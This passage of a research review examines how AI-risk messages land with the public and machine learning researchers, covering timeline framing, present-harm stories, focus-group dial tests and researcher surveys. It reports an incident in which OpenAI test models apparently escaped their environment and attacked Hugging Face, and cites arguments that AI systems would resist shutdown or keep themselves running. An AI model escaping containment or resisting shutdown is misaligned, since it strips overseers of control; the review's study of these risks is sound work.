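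An experiment could separate these explanations by giving each reader one of four leaflets, which put the date at 2029 or 2060 and either include a specific action or don't. If fear causes the disbelief, describing an action should make the 2029 date easier to accept. If readers simply find the date implausible, adding an action should make little difference. If the early date raised support by 0.1 SD with an action and lowered it by 0.1 SD without one, the researchers would need about 780 readers per leaflet, or just over 3,100 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They should also ask readers what they think the action would achieve, because an action that readers consider useless would leave them feeling as helpless as before.

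## Present harms and recent incidents in place of a date

A writer can try to make AI danger feel near by describing something that has already happened instead of naming a year. Examples include a fraud with a cloned voice or an incident in which developers lost control of an AI system. Readers can accept that the event took place without believing a forecast, so this approach may avoid the disbelief that an early date can provoke.

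### What changes along with the timing

Tests of this approach usually compare a present harm with a future catastrophe, which changes the subject as well as the timing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) checked whether people treat the two as one subject. They used factor analysis, which identifies groups of answers that rise and fall together. Ratings of immediate risks, such as biased decisions and misinformation, formed one group, and ratings of existential risks formed another. If present harms were only the near end of a single scale of AI danger, we would expect all the ratings to form one group.

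A test of timing alone would have to keep the harm the same, which is possible for job losses. One leaflet could report that a law firm replaced 40 clerks with AI last year, and another could predict that the firm will do so in 2035. The same comparison can't be made for extinction because it has no present version.

Even the two law firm leaflets would differ in certainty as well as time, because one contains a fact and the other a forecast.

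### Headlines about extinction and about present harms

In 2024, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

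Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short opening texts, all about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, depending on the group. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style.

Everyone then rated various harms. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was the chance of the harm within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so the p-values are corrected for the number of tests. A value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

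| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
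| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but did not displace concern about present harms. Only one of the seven estimates for immediate risks is negative, and that result did not recur in the larger third experiment. The 95 percent interval for impact in that experiment, calculated from the uncorrected p-value, runs from about −0.18 to 0.40, so existential headlines are unlikely to lower the impact rating by more than about 0.2 points out of 10.

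The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this study as showing that the distraction claim is untrue. The study provides weaker evidence for the further idea in the title, that one worry about AI strengthens another. Six of the seven estimates are in that direction, but only the one from the first experiment is significant after the correction.

People rated existential risks lower than immediate risks for both capability and likelihood. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as much more worried about present risks. The ratings don't establish this, because they covered how probable and how significant the harms were, and a person can think extinction is improbable but still worry about it more than about biased software.

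Timing may explain part of the gap. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2060 would give a low answer about the next ten years, however dangerous they think it will be. But the capability question had no time limit and showed the same gap, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

Surprisingly, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks. They may have given both high scores, or few of them may have taken the catastrophe literally.

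Hoes and Gilardi concentrate on the distraction question and give no figures for how much the headlines about immediate harms changed people's views. Their study therefore lacks the comparison that would be most useful to a campaigner choosing between the two subjects.

### Which messages people prefer

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did compare topics directly. In October 2025 they tested three messages on each of six themes (jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk) with 1,063 Americans. They wanted to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

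The researchers used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores zero. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey, enough to measure its average popularity quite precisely.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

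The method ranks messages against one another, so one theme must come last even if all six are persuasive. A theme can therefore rank low even when many people are concerned about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Trippenbach and colleagues also had no control group and asked people what would persuade them, which people may not know.

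Their focus groups give a reason to doubt the top theme in particular. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Menon and Zhang's vignettes about AI and jobs similarly raised concern without raising support for policies.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete and immediate risks mobilize people while diffuse, long-term ones don't. The ranking only partly supports this. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health, although AI is already affecting people's mental health and nobody has yet used it to cause mass destruction. Some of the appeal of the job messages also came from fears about future employment. People seem to have responded to the kind of harm at least as much as to how soon it might happen.

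The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message, in which a speaker described an AI therapist that made them doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Only three messages covered existential risk, so a better-written set might have raised that theme's score too, though the researchers found that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation.

Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public on AI, and their coauthors work at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They had already argued against extinction messages on psychological grounds, and they present the survey as validating that argument. The ranking may still be right, but this is a reason to rely more on the scores than on the team's interpretation of them.

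One of those psychological arguments is that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which AI improves faster and faster, may feel unrealistic to them. This would explain why readers disbelieve early dates even when they have nothing against the source. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this or their other explanations apply to AI.

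Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the major statements and summits on AI risk. They rose in late August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. This evidence comes from behavior rather than survey answers, and it suggests that a real case can draw attention to regulation where expert warnings did not. But search figures depend heavily on how much the media cover a story, and a search doesn't show what the person wants the government to do.

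A campaign about present harms may also win support for different laws than a campaign about catastrophic risk would. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to measures that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

### One victim or many

A writer can also make a danger more vivid without changing when it happens. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarizes an experiment on this that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single identifiable victim and one with statistics about the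 scale of the problem.

Concern rose after every story. It was 0.06 higher on the study's scale after the versions with a victim, a small difference on any ordinary rating scale. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016), but that possibility is not negligible.

Participants also rated how vivid the story was, and vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Whether the risk felt controllable accounted for almost none of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that victims raise concern by making the risk vivid, but some readers may describe a story as vivid because it alarmed them.

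The most compelling version was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only hypothetical story set in the future, while the others came from news reports. A story can evidently be vivid without being near, which counts against the idea that readers need a present harm to picture the danger. But the comparison is confounded by severity, because a nerve agent is deadlier than a deepfake. The result therefore doesn't show that a future setting helps, only that it didn't prevent this story from being the most compelling.

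It is unclear whether the finding extends to existential risk. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post doubted it, because making such scenarios specific seems to backfire. It might do so because every added detail is one more thing that has to come true, which makes a full account of how AI destroys humanity less probable than the bare claim that it could. A reader who finds one step silly may also reject the whole story, as some people did with the 14-month wait for a specialist in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study.

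Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum version, objected to the goal of raising concern unless people also learn something true about the risk. The reply conceded that the post had been imprecise about the outcome. The objection matters for present harms because a sad story about a chatbot may raise a reader's concern about "AI risk" without teaching them anything about the danger the campaigner has in mind.

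### Executives' warnings and an actual incident

An incident that resembles the future danger could avoid that problem. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that models OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. Many observers called the incident a warning shot.

The opinion research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI at the time. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial to show how they react to each part of a script as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

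In the first script, Engagious argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm said the future risks had come across as conjecture in the first round but seemed plausible in the second.

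The first script failed, possibly because listeners did not trust its source. A Quinnipiac poll found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An account of an incident depends less on trust in the speaker, because listeners can look up the incident.

This is weak evidence, however. Participants were not randomly assigned to scripts, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade from the start. The memo doesn't give the number of participants or any scores. OpenAI had disclosed the incident a week before the first round, and news about AI kept changing between rounds.

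Engagious also dropped the script's argument that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think applied to them. The replacement argument, that AI is dehumanizing, scored much better. The new script also admitted that AI danger sounds like science fiction or Hollywood, and participants then brought up films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That admission may have made the speaker seem more honest and contributed some of the gain in plausibility.

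Both scripts started with present problems and moved on to catastrophe, so the firm did not test whether an incident works on its own. A randomized test could use two scripts that are identical except for one passage, which would contain either the executives' warnings or the incident.

The firm may not have needed greater plausibility to achieve its political aim. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a way to turn them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

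National polls show little change, so the incident may not have persuaded the country as a whole the way it seems to have persuaded these groups. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 53 percent of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The question was only about daily life, though, and a person could become more afraid of uncontrolled AI without changing their answer.

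Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) gives a more dramatic impression. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. Chance alone could produce a three-point difference between two polls of this size. Both polls also came after OpenAI's disclosure, so they don't compare opinion before and after the incident.

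Also in September, according to Reuters, an Anthropic researcher left over fears for humanity's survival, and another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger's estimate is itself a dated warning, so even a clear rise in concern could have come from the incident, the warning or both.

### Evidence that a danger is real and claims about when it will arrive

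An incident and a date give a reader different information. The hypothetical reader in the earlier calculation thought that transformative AI, if it came, would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Believing an early date raised this reader's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2036 from 2 to 8 percent, but left the estimate for 2100 at 9 percent.

Suppose this reader instead learns that AI models have escaped from a test and attacked a company. They consider such an event 2.25 times as likely if transformative AI would be catastrophic as if it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of catastrophe rise from 1:9 to 2.25:9, a probability of 2.25 / 11.25 = 20 percent. Both original risks therefore double, from 2 to 4 percent by 2036 and from 9 to 18 percent by 2100. In this example, the incident changes the reader's answer to a survey question about the century more than the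 date does, but changes their answer about the next ten years less.

An incident also gives readers information about timing. Someone who thought AI capable of hacking a company was 20 years away learns that it already exists, and may bring their other forecasts forward too. Engagious doesn't report asking anyone when they expected a catastrophe or how likely they thought it was, so its results can't show whether the incident changed one of those beliefs or both.

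An incident can also persuade people for poor reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A listener who has just heard about one escaped model may overestimate how often models escape. Another listener may be reassured, because Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited and humanity survived. Machine learning researchers, who tend to want technical evidence, may ask how the models got out before drawing either conclusion.

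People also can't tell from an incident how much time is left. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. People can hold either view without a date in mind, but a campaigner who wants a law passed this year rather than in ten years still has to explain why it can't wait.

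## How machine learning researchers respond to short timelines

No published experiment appears to have given machine learning researchers the same AI warning with different arrival dates. The evidence on how they react to short timelines is therefore indirect, and comes from an experiment with four very different readings, a set of interviews, ratings of essays and surveys of researchers' own expectations. Their reactions matter outside the field because journalists and officials often ask them whether a warning deserves attention.

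### An experiment with four readings

The closest thing to a test of how researchers respond to timeline dates is a survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in the field, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading a short, randomly assigned text.

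One text came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field describes as a vivid scenario set in the near future. The second was an essay by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, about machines that pursue the wrong goals. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general. The control text was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

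Opinions drifted slightly toward concern after the readings, but no text had a significant effect. Field takes this as a sign that researchers' worldviews are hard to shift, but the experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so a difference between two texts had to be about 0.85 SD to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading makes the test more sensitive, but if those answers correlate at 0.7, the detectable difference is still 0.6 SD.

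A significant difference wouldn't have isolated the date anyway, because the texts also differed in author, subject and tone.

Field asked respondents for written comments on what they found most implausible about their reading. One complained that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph", and another compared the reasoning to Ray Kurzweil's projections from Moore's law. Both seem to have read Aschenbrenner, and both objected more to how the text arrived at an early date than to the date itself. By contrast, a member of the public who reads "2029" in a leaflet has little to judge it by except the publisher.

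### "Too far away to be worth worrying about"

One of Field's nine statements was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. Before the reading, 42 percent agreed with the statement. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.9, people in industry 2.9 and academics 3.2.

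Although that seems to make distance in time a major reason for unconcern, which an earlier date would remove, 77 percent also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19 percent must have agreed with both statements, since 42 and 77 add up to 119. Perhaps they think AI could cause a catastrophe long before it outperforms the best scientists. The first statement also combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 and worries about it would disagree, as would someone who expects it in 2029.

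Field reports a strong correlation between views on risk and "timelines", which here means respondents' answers about when people *should* build AGI. Respondents who thought of AI as a controllable tool wanted AGI sooner. The correlation doesn't show whether expecting AGI sooner makes anyone more or less concerned.

A lack of background knowledge may be a bigger obstacle than distance in time. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. They would be given an early date for a danger without knowing the central argument for it.

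People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the skepticism, but worry could just as well lead people to read more about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program in which Field ran the survey.

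### What researchers said in interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers about these questions at greater length. Of these, 92 were selected from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference. At some point, 75 percent said that humanity would eventually develop advanced AI, which Gates defined only loosely. The dates they predicted varied enormously.

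| Expected arrival | Share of those who expected advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 32% |
| In 50 to 200 years | 40% |
| In more than 200 years | 18% |
| Very wide range | 28% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because several people gave more than one answer. Only about a quarter of all interviewees mentioned a date within 50 years, and 22 percent thought advanced AI would never arrive, most often because they couldn't see how progress at the time would lead to it.

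Gates then presented two arguments for concern: highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Interviewees were split on both. Of those who disagreed, many expected developers to solve these problems in the normal course of their work or catch them in testing. Others thought that nobody would design a system with such incentives, or that human oversight would contain it. Their main reasons for rejecting the arguments did not include the problems being too far off.

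An early date answers few of these objections. It could weaken the first, because developers would have less time to solve a problem if the technology arrived in three years, but it wouldn't affect whether testing works. However, Gates asked whether the arguments were valid, and a researcher can consider an argument valid and still ignore it for now. Interviewees had little reason to mention dates when answering that question, so their answers probably understate how much timing mattered to them.

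Researchers who found either argument valid were quite likely to think advanced AI would eventually happen, but many who expected advanced AI still rejected the arguments.

Some interviewees changed their forecasts as they talked. Thirty people said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive, and nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four of these interviews that were checked, the estimate came later in the conversation. But only two of the nine mentioned a date within 50 years, and four put it more than 200 years away. A researcher who moves from "never" to a date that distant has changed their mind, but would still not find a short-timeline message easy to accept. Gates's team had the impression that people who had never thought about the question revised their estimates most readily, which is consistent with messages having weaker effects on people who already know an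 issue well.

Five to six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high compared with the effects of short texts on the public. However, there was no comparison group, and people may have overstated the influence of a conversation they had enjoyed. The interviews also covered many topics, so the effect can't be attributed to timelines or any other single topic.

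### Technical grounding and trust

Gates's team also ran a pilot study of which introductions to AI safety appeal to researchers. About 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR went through eight essays and talks in a set order. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers liked Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* best. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by Samuel Bowman for language researchers came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Ajeya Cotra's essay and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. In general, the researchers liked technical material by other machine learning researchers and disliked philosophical material. They repeatedly complained about speculation, an emphasis on fear and a lack of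 empirical evidence.

Technical grounding explains this ranking better than timing does, since an early date was not among the recurring complaints. But the complaint "speculative" could easily cover a forecast that a reader finds too early. A commenter on the results also pointed out that the less popular pieces were more direct about existential risk. These explanations can't be separated, because the eight items differ in many ways and everyone saw them in the same order. The ratings also measured how much the researchers liked the material, and people can like an essay without becoming more concerned.

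Such rankings depend heavily on which other texts are included. Russell's essay ranked in the middle of the list in Gates's study, but readers in Field's survey rated it the most convincing of four texts. The other three were pieces by Aschenbrenner and Joy and a magazine article.

A difference in outlook may explain some of these preferences. According to Field, Steinhardt's essays contrast an engineering approach, which starts from problems that existing systems already have, with a philosophical one, which reasons about the limit of very advanced systems. A warning for engineers would therefore begin with something a current model did and explain why more capable models might do it more. It could then give a date by estimating when those models will exist.

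Researchers also judge the source of a claim. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several criticized a large survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts. Some pointed to its funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern.

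Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it. Van Erven complained that the scenarios were vague about how humanity would go extinct, what the AI could do and when it would be able to do it. So leaving out the date doesn't necessarily protect a warning's credibility with researchers, because some may take the omission as a sign that the writer hasn't thought the scenario through.

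### How the question changes the forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The press took its headline date of 2047 for human-level AI from this survey. Grace and colleagues randomly varied the wording of many questions, which moved the answers by decades.

For each milestone, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of reaching it. The other half received fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and estimated the chance that AI would reach the milestone within each. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

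They also described full human-level performance in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could do the same for every *occupation*.

| What respondents forecast | Date with a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, giving years for fixed probabilities | 2040 |
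| All tasks, giving probabilities for fixed years | 2057 |
| All tasks, both groups combined | 2047 |
| All occupations, both groups combined | 2116 |

Asking for a probability instead of a year doubled the estimated time to high-level machine intelligence, from 17 years to 34. The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is even larger, although an occupation is hardly more than a collection of tasks. Wording may not explain the whole gap. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of several jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

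These effects come from how a question was framed, whereas a timeline framing changes the warning. Respondents supplied the dates themselves rather than being told that AI would arrive in 2040 or 2057, so the results can't show how researchers would react to an early date.

They do suggest that a researcher's own forecast may be too unstable to be a reliable baseline for judging a warning. Suppose one wording of a question leads a researcher to forecast 2040. A warning that gives a date of 2032 is then eight years earlier than their forecast. If the other wording had led the same researcher to forecast 2057, the warning would be 25 years earlier and would sound much more extreme. In the earlier averaging example, where a message loses weight as the gap grows, the researcher would give the warning 45 percent as much weight as their own view in the first case and 8 percent in the second.

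The wording also matters for warnings, because a writer could cite this one survey and truthfully attribute either 2040 or 2116 to thousands of AI researchers.

Grace and colleagues also varied the wording of a question about risk. When they asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, 47 percent of 1,321 respondents put it at 10 percent or more. When they added the words "within the next 100 years", 41 percent of 655 respondents did. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. The second figure should be no higher, because the risk within a limited period can't exceed the risk over the whole future. Since the wording was randomly assigned, the difference can be attributed to the time limit, but it shows only that researchers took the limit into account. A limit of 100 years is also much longer than a short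 timeline.

### Earlier forecasts without more concern

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' forecast for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. If an earlier date raised perceived risk, researchers' concern should have increased between the two surveys.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
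| Respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance | 48% | 38% |
| Average probability of extremely bad outcomes | 14% | 9% |
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% |
| Respondents who want society to prioritize AI safety research more | 68% | 70% |

Concern stayed the same or fell, depending on the measure. This is evidence against a simple urgency effect, but not very strong evidence. The surveys had different respondents, and the later one covered six publication venues instead of two, although respondents from the new venues gave similar answers. ChatGPT was also released between the surveys, and using it may have shortened researchers' timelines and made AI seem more familiar.

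The survey question was about the long run, so a shorter timeline alone gave researchers no reason to change their answers. The surveys don't show whether researchers had become more worried about the next ten years.

Differences between groups in 2023 are also hard to interpret. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the others. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had studied in North America or Europe. But they also gave extremely good outcomes a higher probability, 15 percent compared with 10 percent for those who had studied in North America. Perhaps people who expect AI sooner think both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are more likely, or perhaps the regions differ for reasons unrelated to timing.

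Grace and colleagues gave survey respondents a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Of the respondents, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A short-timeline message could make a difference here, since it is meant to convince people that an important problem is also urgent.

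Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when 35 percent of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 percent chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different questions, and a person can support slowing down without feeling optimistic about it. The newer result also doesn't show whether short timelines changed anyone's mind, because researchers could have been reacting to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

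### Whether expertise makes an early date believable

Machine learning researchers see AI systems fail in ways that users never notice, which could make a short timeline sound naive to them. In Field's survey, only 27 percent agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. A researcher who thinks the field still needs a fundamental breakthrough will give a 2029 timeline a very low prior. In the earlier Bayesian example, a reader with such a prior lost most of their trust in the source.

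Survey evidence from the public points weakly in the same direction. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Swedes who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later. The correlation, which covers only the third of respondents who thought such AI would ever exist, was 0.14, so self-rated knowledge accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in dates. Knowledge had no significant correlation with the dates people gave for any of the other five developments, including AI that can do all jobs as well as humans. With six correlations, there is about a one-in-four chance of at least one significant result even if knowledge makes no difference. People who rate their knowledge as good are also not necessarily experts.

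The opposite argument is that people who follow AI closely have watched it improve faster than they expected. In the 2023 survey, 60 percent of researchers said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17 percent said the first half. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 expected human-level AI even sooner, with a median of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their combined forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were about right, but they overestimated how much attention the public would give AI, which suggests that a warning may not have the same effect on outsiders.

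These forecasters were not typical researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes what seems to be the same group as junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040 and think it might have horrible consequences. People with such views are more likely to answer a survey about AI progress. Their accuracy in forecasting benchmark results over one year also only modestly supports their date for human-level AI.

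The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median date for AGI is 2050, underestimated AI progress on at least one benchmark. The median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores on other sets could be lower.

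Employees of the leading AI companies have gone furthest in publicly accepting short timelines. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research." It asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing that work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among the signatories. In September, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). However, people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at these companies, so employees' views may not come from what they have seen there.

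Expertise seems to matter less than either argument suggests. Grace and colleagues found that neither a researcher's time in the field nor their citation count had a significant effect on the forecast date, though the groups had about 35 to 65 people each, so the comparison could have missed moderate differences. Thinking about the subject may matter more, at least for concern. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median probability of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. Concern may be what leads people to think about the question, as Grace and colleagues note about a similar result.

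A 2029 date would therefore probably sound more plausible to people at a leading AI company than to people in a university department. This is an inference from what each group already believes, and it doesn't show that the date would persuade anyone, since an employee who already expects 2029 would learn nothing new from it.

### Limits that AI has since overcome

Some of the reasons researchers gave for doubting early dates have not lasted. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models lack "the reasoning abilities required to synthesise new knowledge." In the 2023 survey, researchers expected only six of 39 tasks to take more than ten years, and one of the six was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, at least seven years ahead of that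 forecast. The survey's milestone was stricter, because it required the AI to work without further human input.

Experts still disagreed sharply in 2025 about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in one survey put the chance at 81 percent, while another quarter put it at 30 percent.

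The same respondent in Field's survey described language models as "non-agential", meaning they don't act on their own. The computer scientist Dawn Song points out in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. In 2023, researchers expected that AI would not be able to find and fix a security flaw in a widely used open-source project for most of a decade.

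The incident at Hugging Face is relevant to two other objections from Gates's interviews. Some researchers had said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems before taking an interest in alignment research, and the incident was such an example. Others trusted developers to catch problems in testing before release, and the incident began during a test.

Field's respondent also denied that AI has drives of its own, and proving a theorem doesn't show that it does. Nor does it settle whether existing methods can lead to AI that does everything. When one objection fails, researchers may also replace it with another. The interviews and Field's survey are too old to show whether people who once cited these limits now find an early date more believable, but a new survey could measure this directly.

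### A test that researchers could run

Experiments on machine learning researchers are feasible. Baobao Zhang, who later ran the experiment on the American public with Anil Menon, helped conduct one of the earlier surveys in 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the survey included randomized experiments and that 524 of the 3,030 researchers contacted (17 percent) completed at least part of it.

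Comparing responses to an early and a late date would need a larger sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 people. At the 15 percent response rate that Grace and colleagues achieved, that means inviting about 2,600 people per group.

| Design | Responses needed | Invitations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two dates, effect of 0.2 SD, 15% response | 784 | 5,200 |
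| The same, but only 8% respond and finish the reading, as in Field's survey | 784 | 9,800 |
| Two dates and a warning with no date, 0.2 SD, 15% response | 1,176 | 7,800 |
| Two dates, effect of 0.1 SD, 15% response | 3,136 | 20,900 |

In 2023, Grace and colleagues had working email addresses for 18,459 researchers who had published at six venues, enough for every design in the table except the last. They paid each participant $50 after a pilot showed the payment raised the response rate. At that rate, paying participants in the simplest design would cost $39,200.

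Asking researchers for their views before the warning would reduce the number of participants needed, to about 200 per group if answers before and after correlate at 0.7. It would also show whether people with different forecasts react in opposite ways. The full sample of 784 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting this if the early date raised concern by 0.2 SD among the half who already expect AI soon and lowered it equally among the other half. Asking about dates can itself change people's forecasts, so it would be best to ask everyone in the same words, about a week before the warning.

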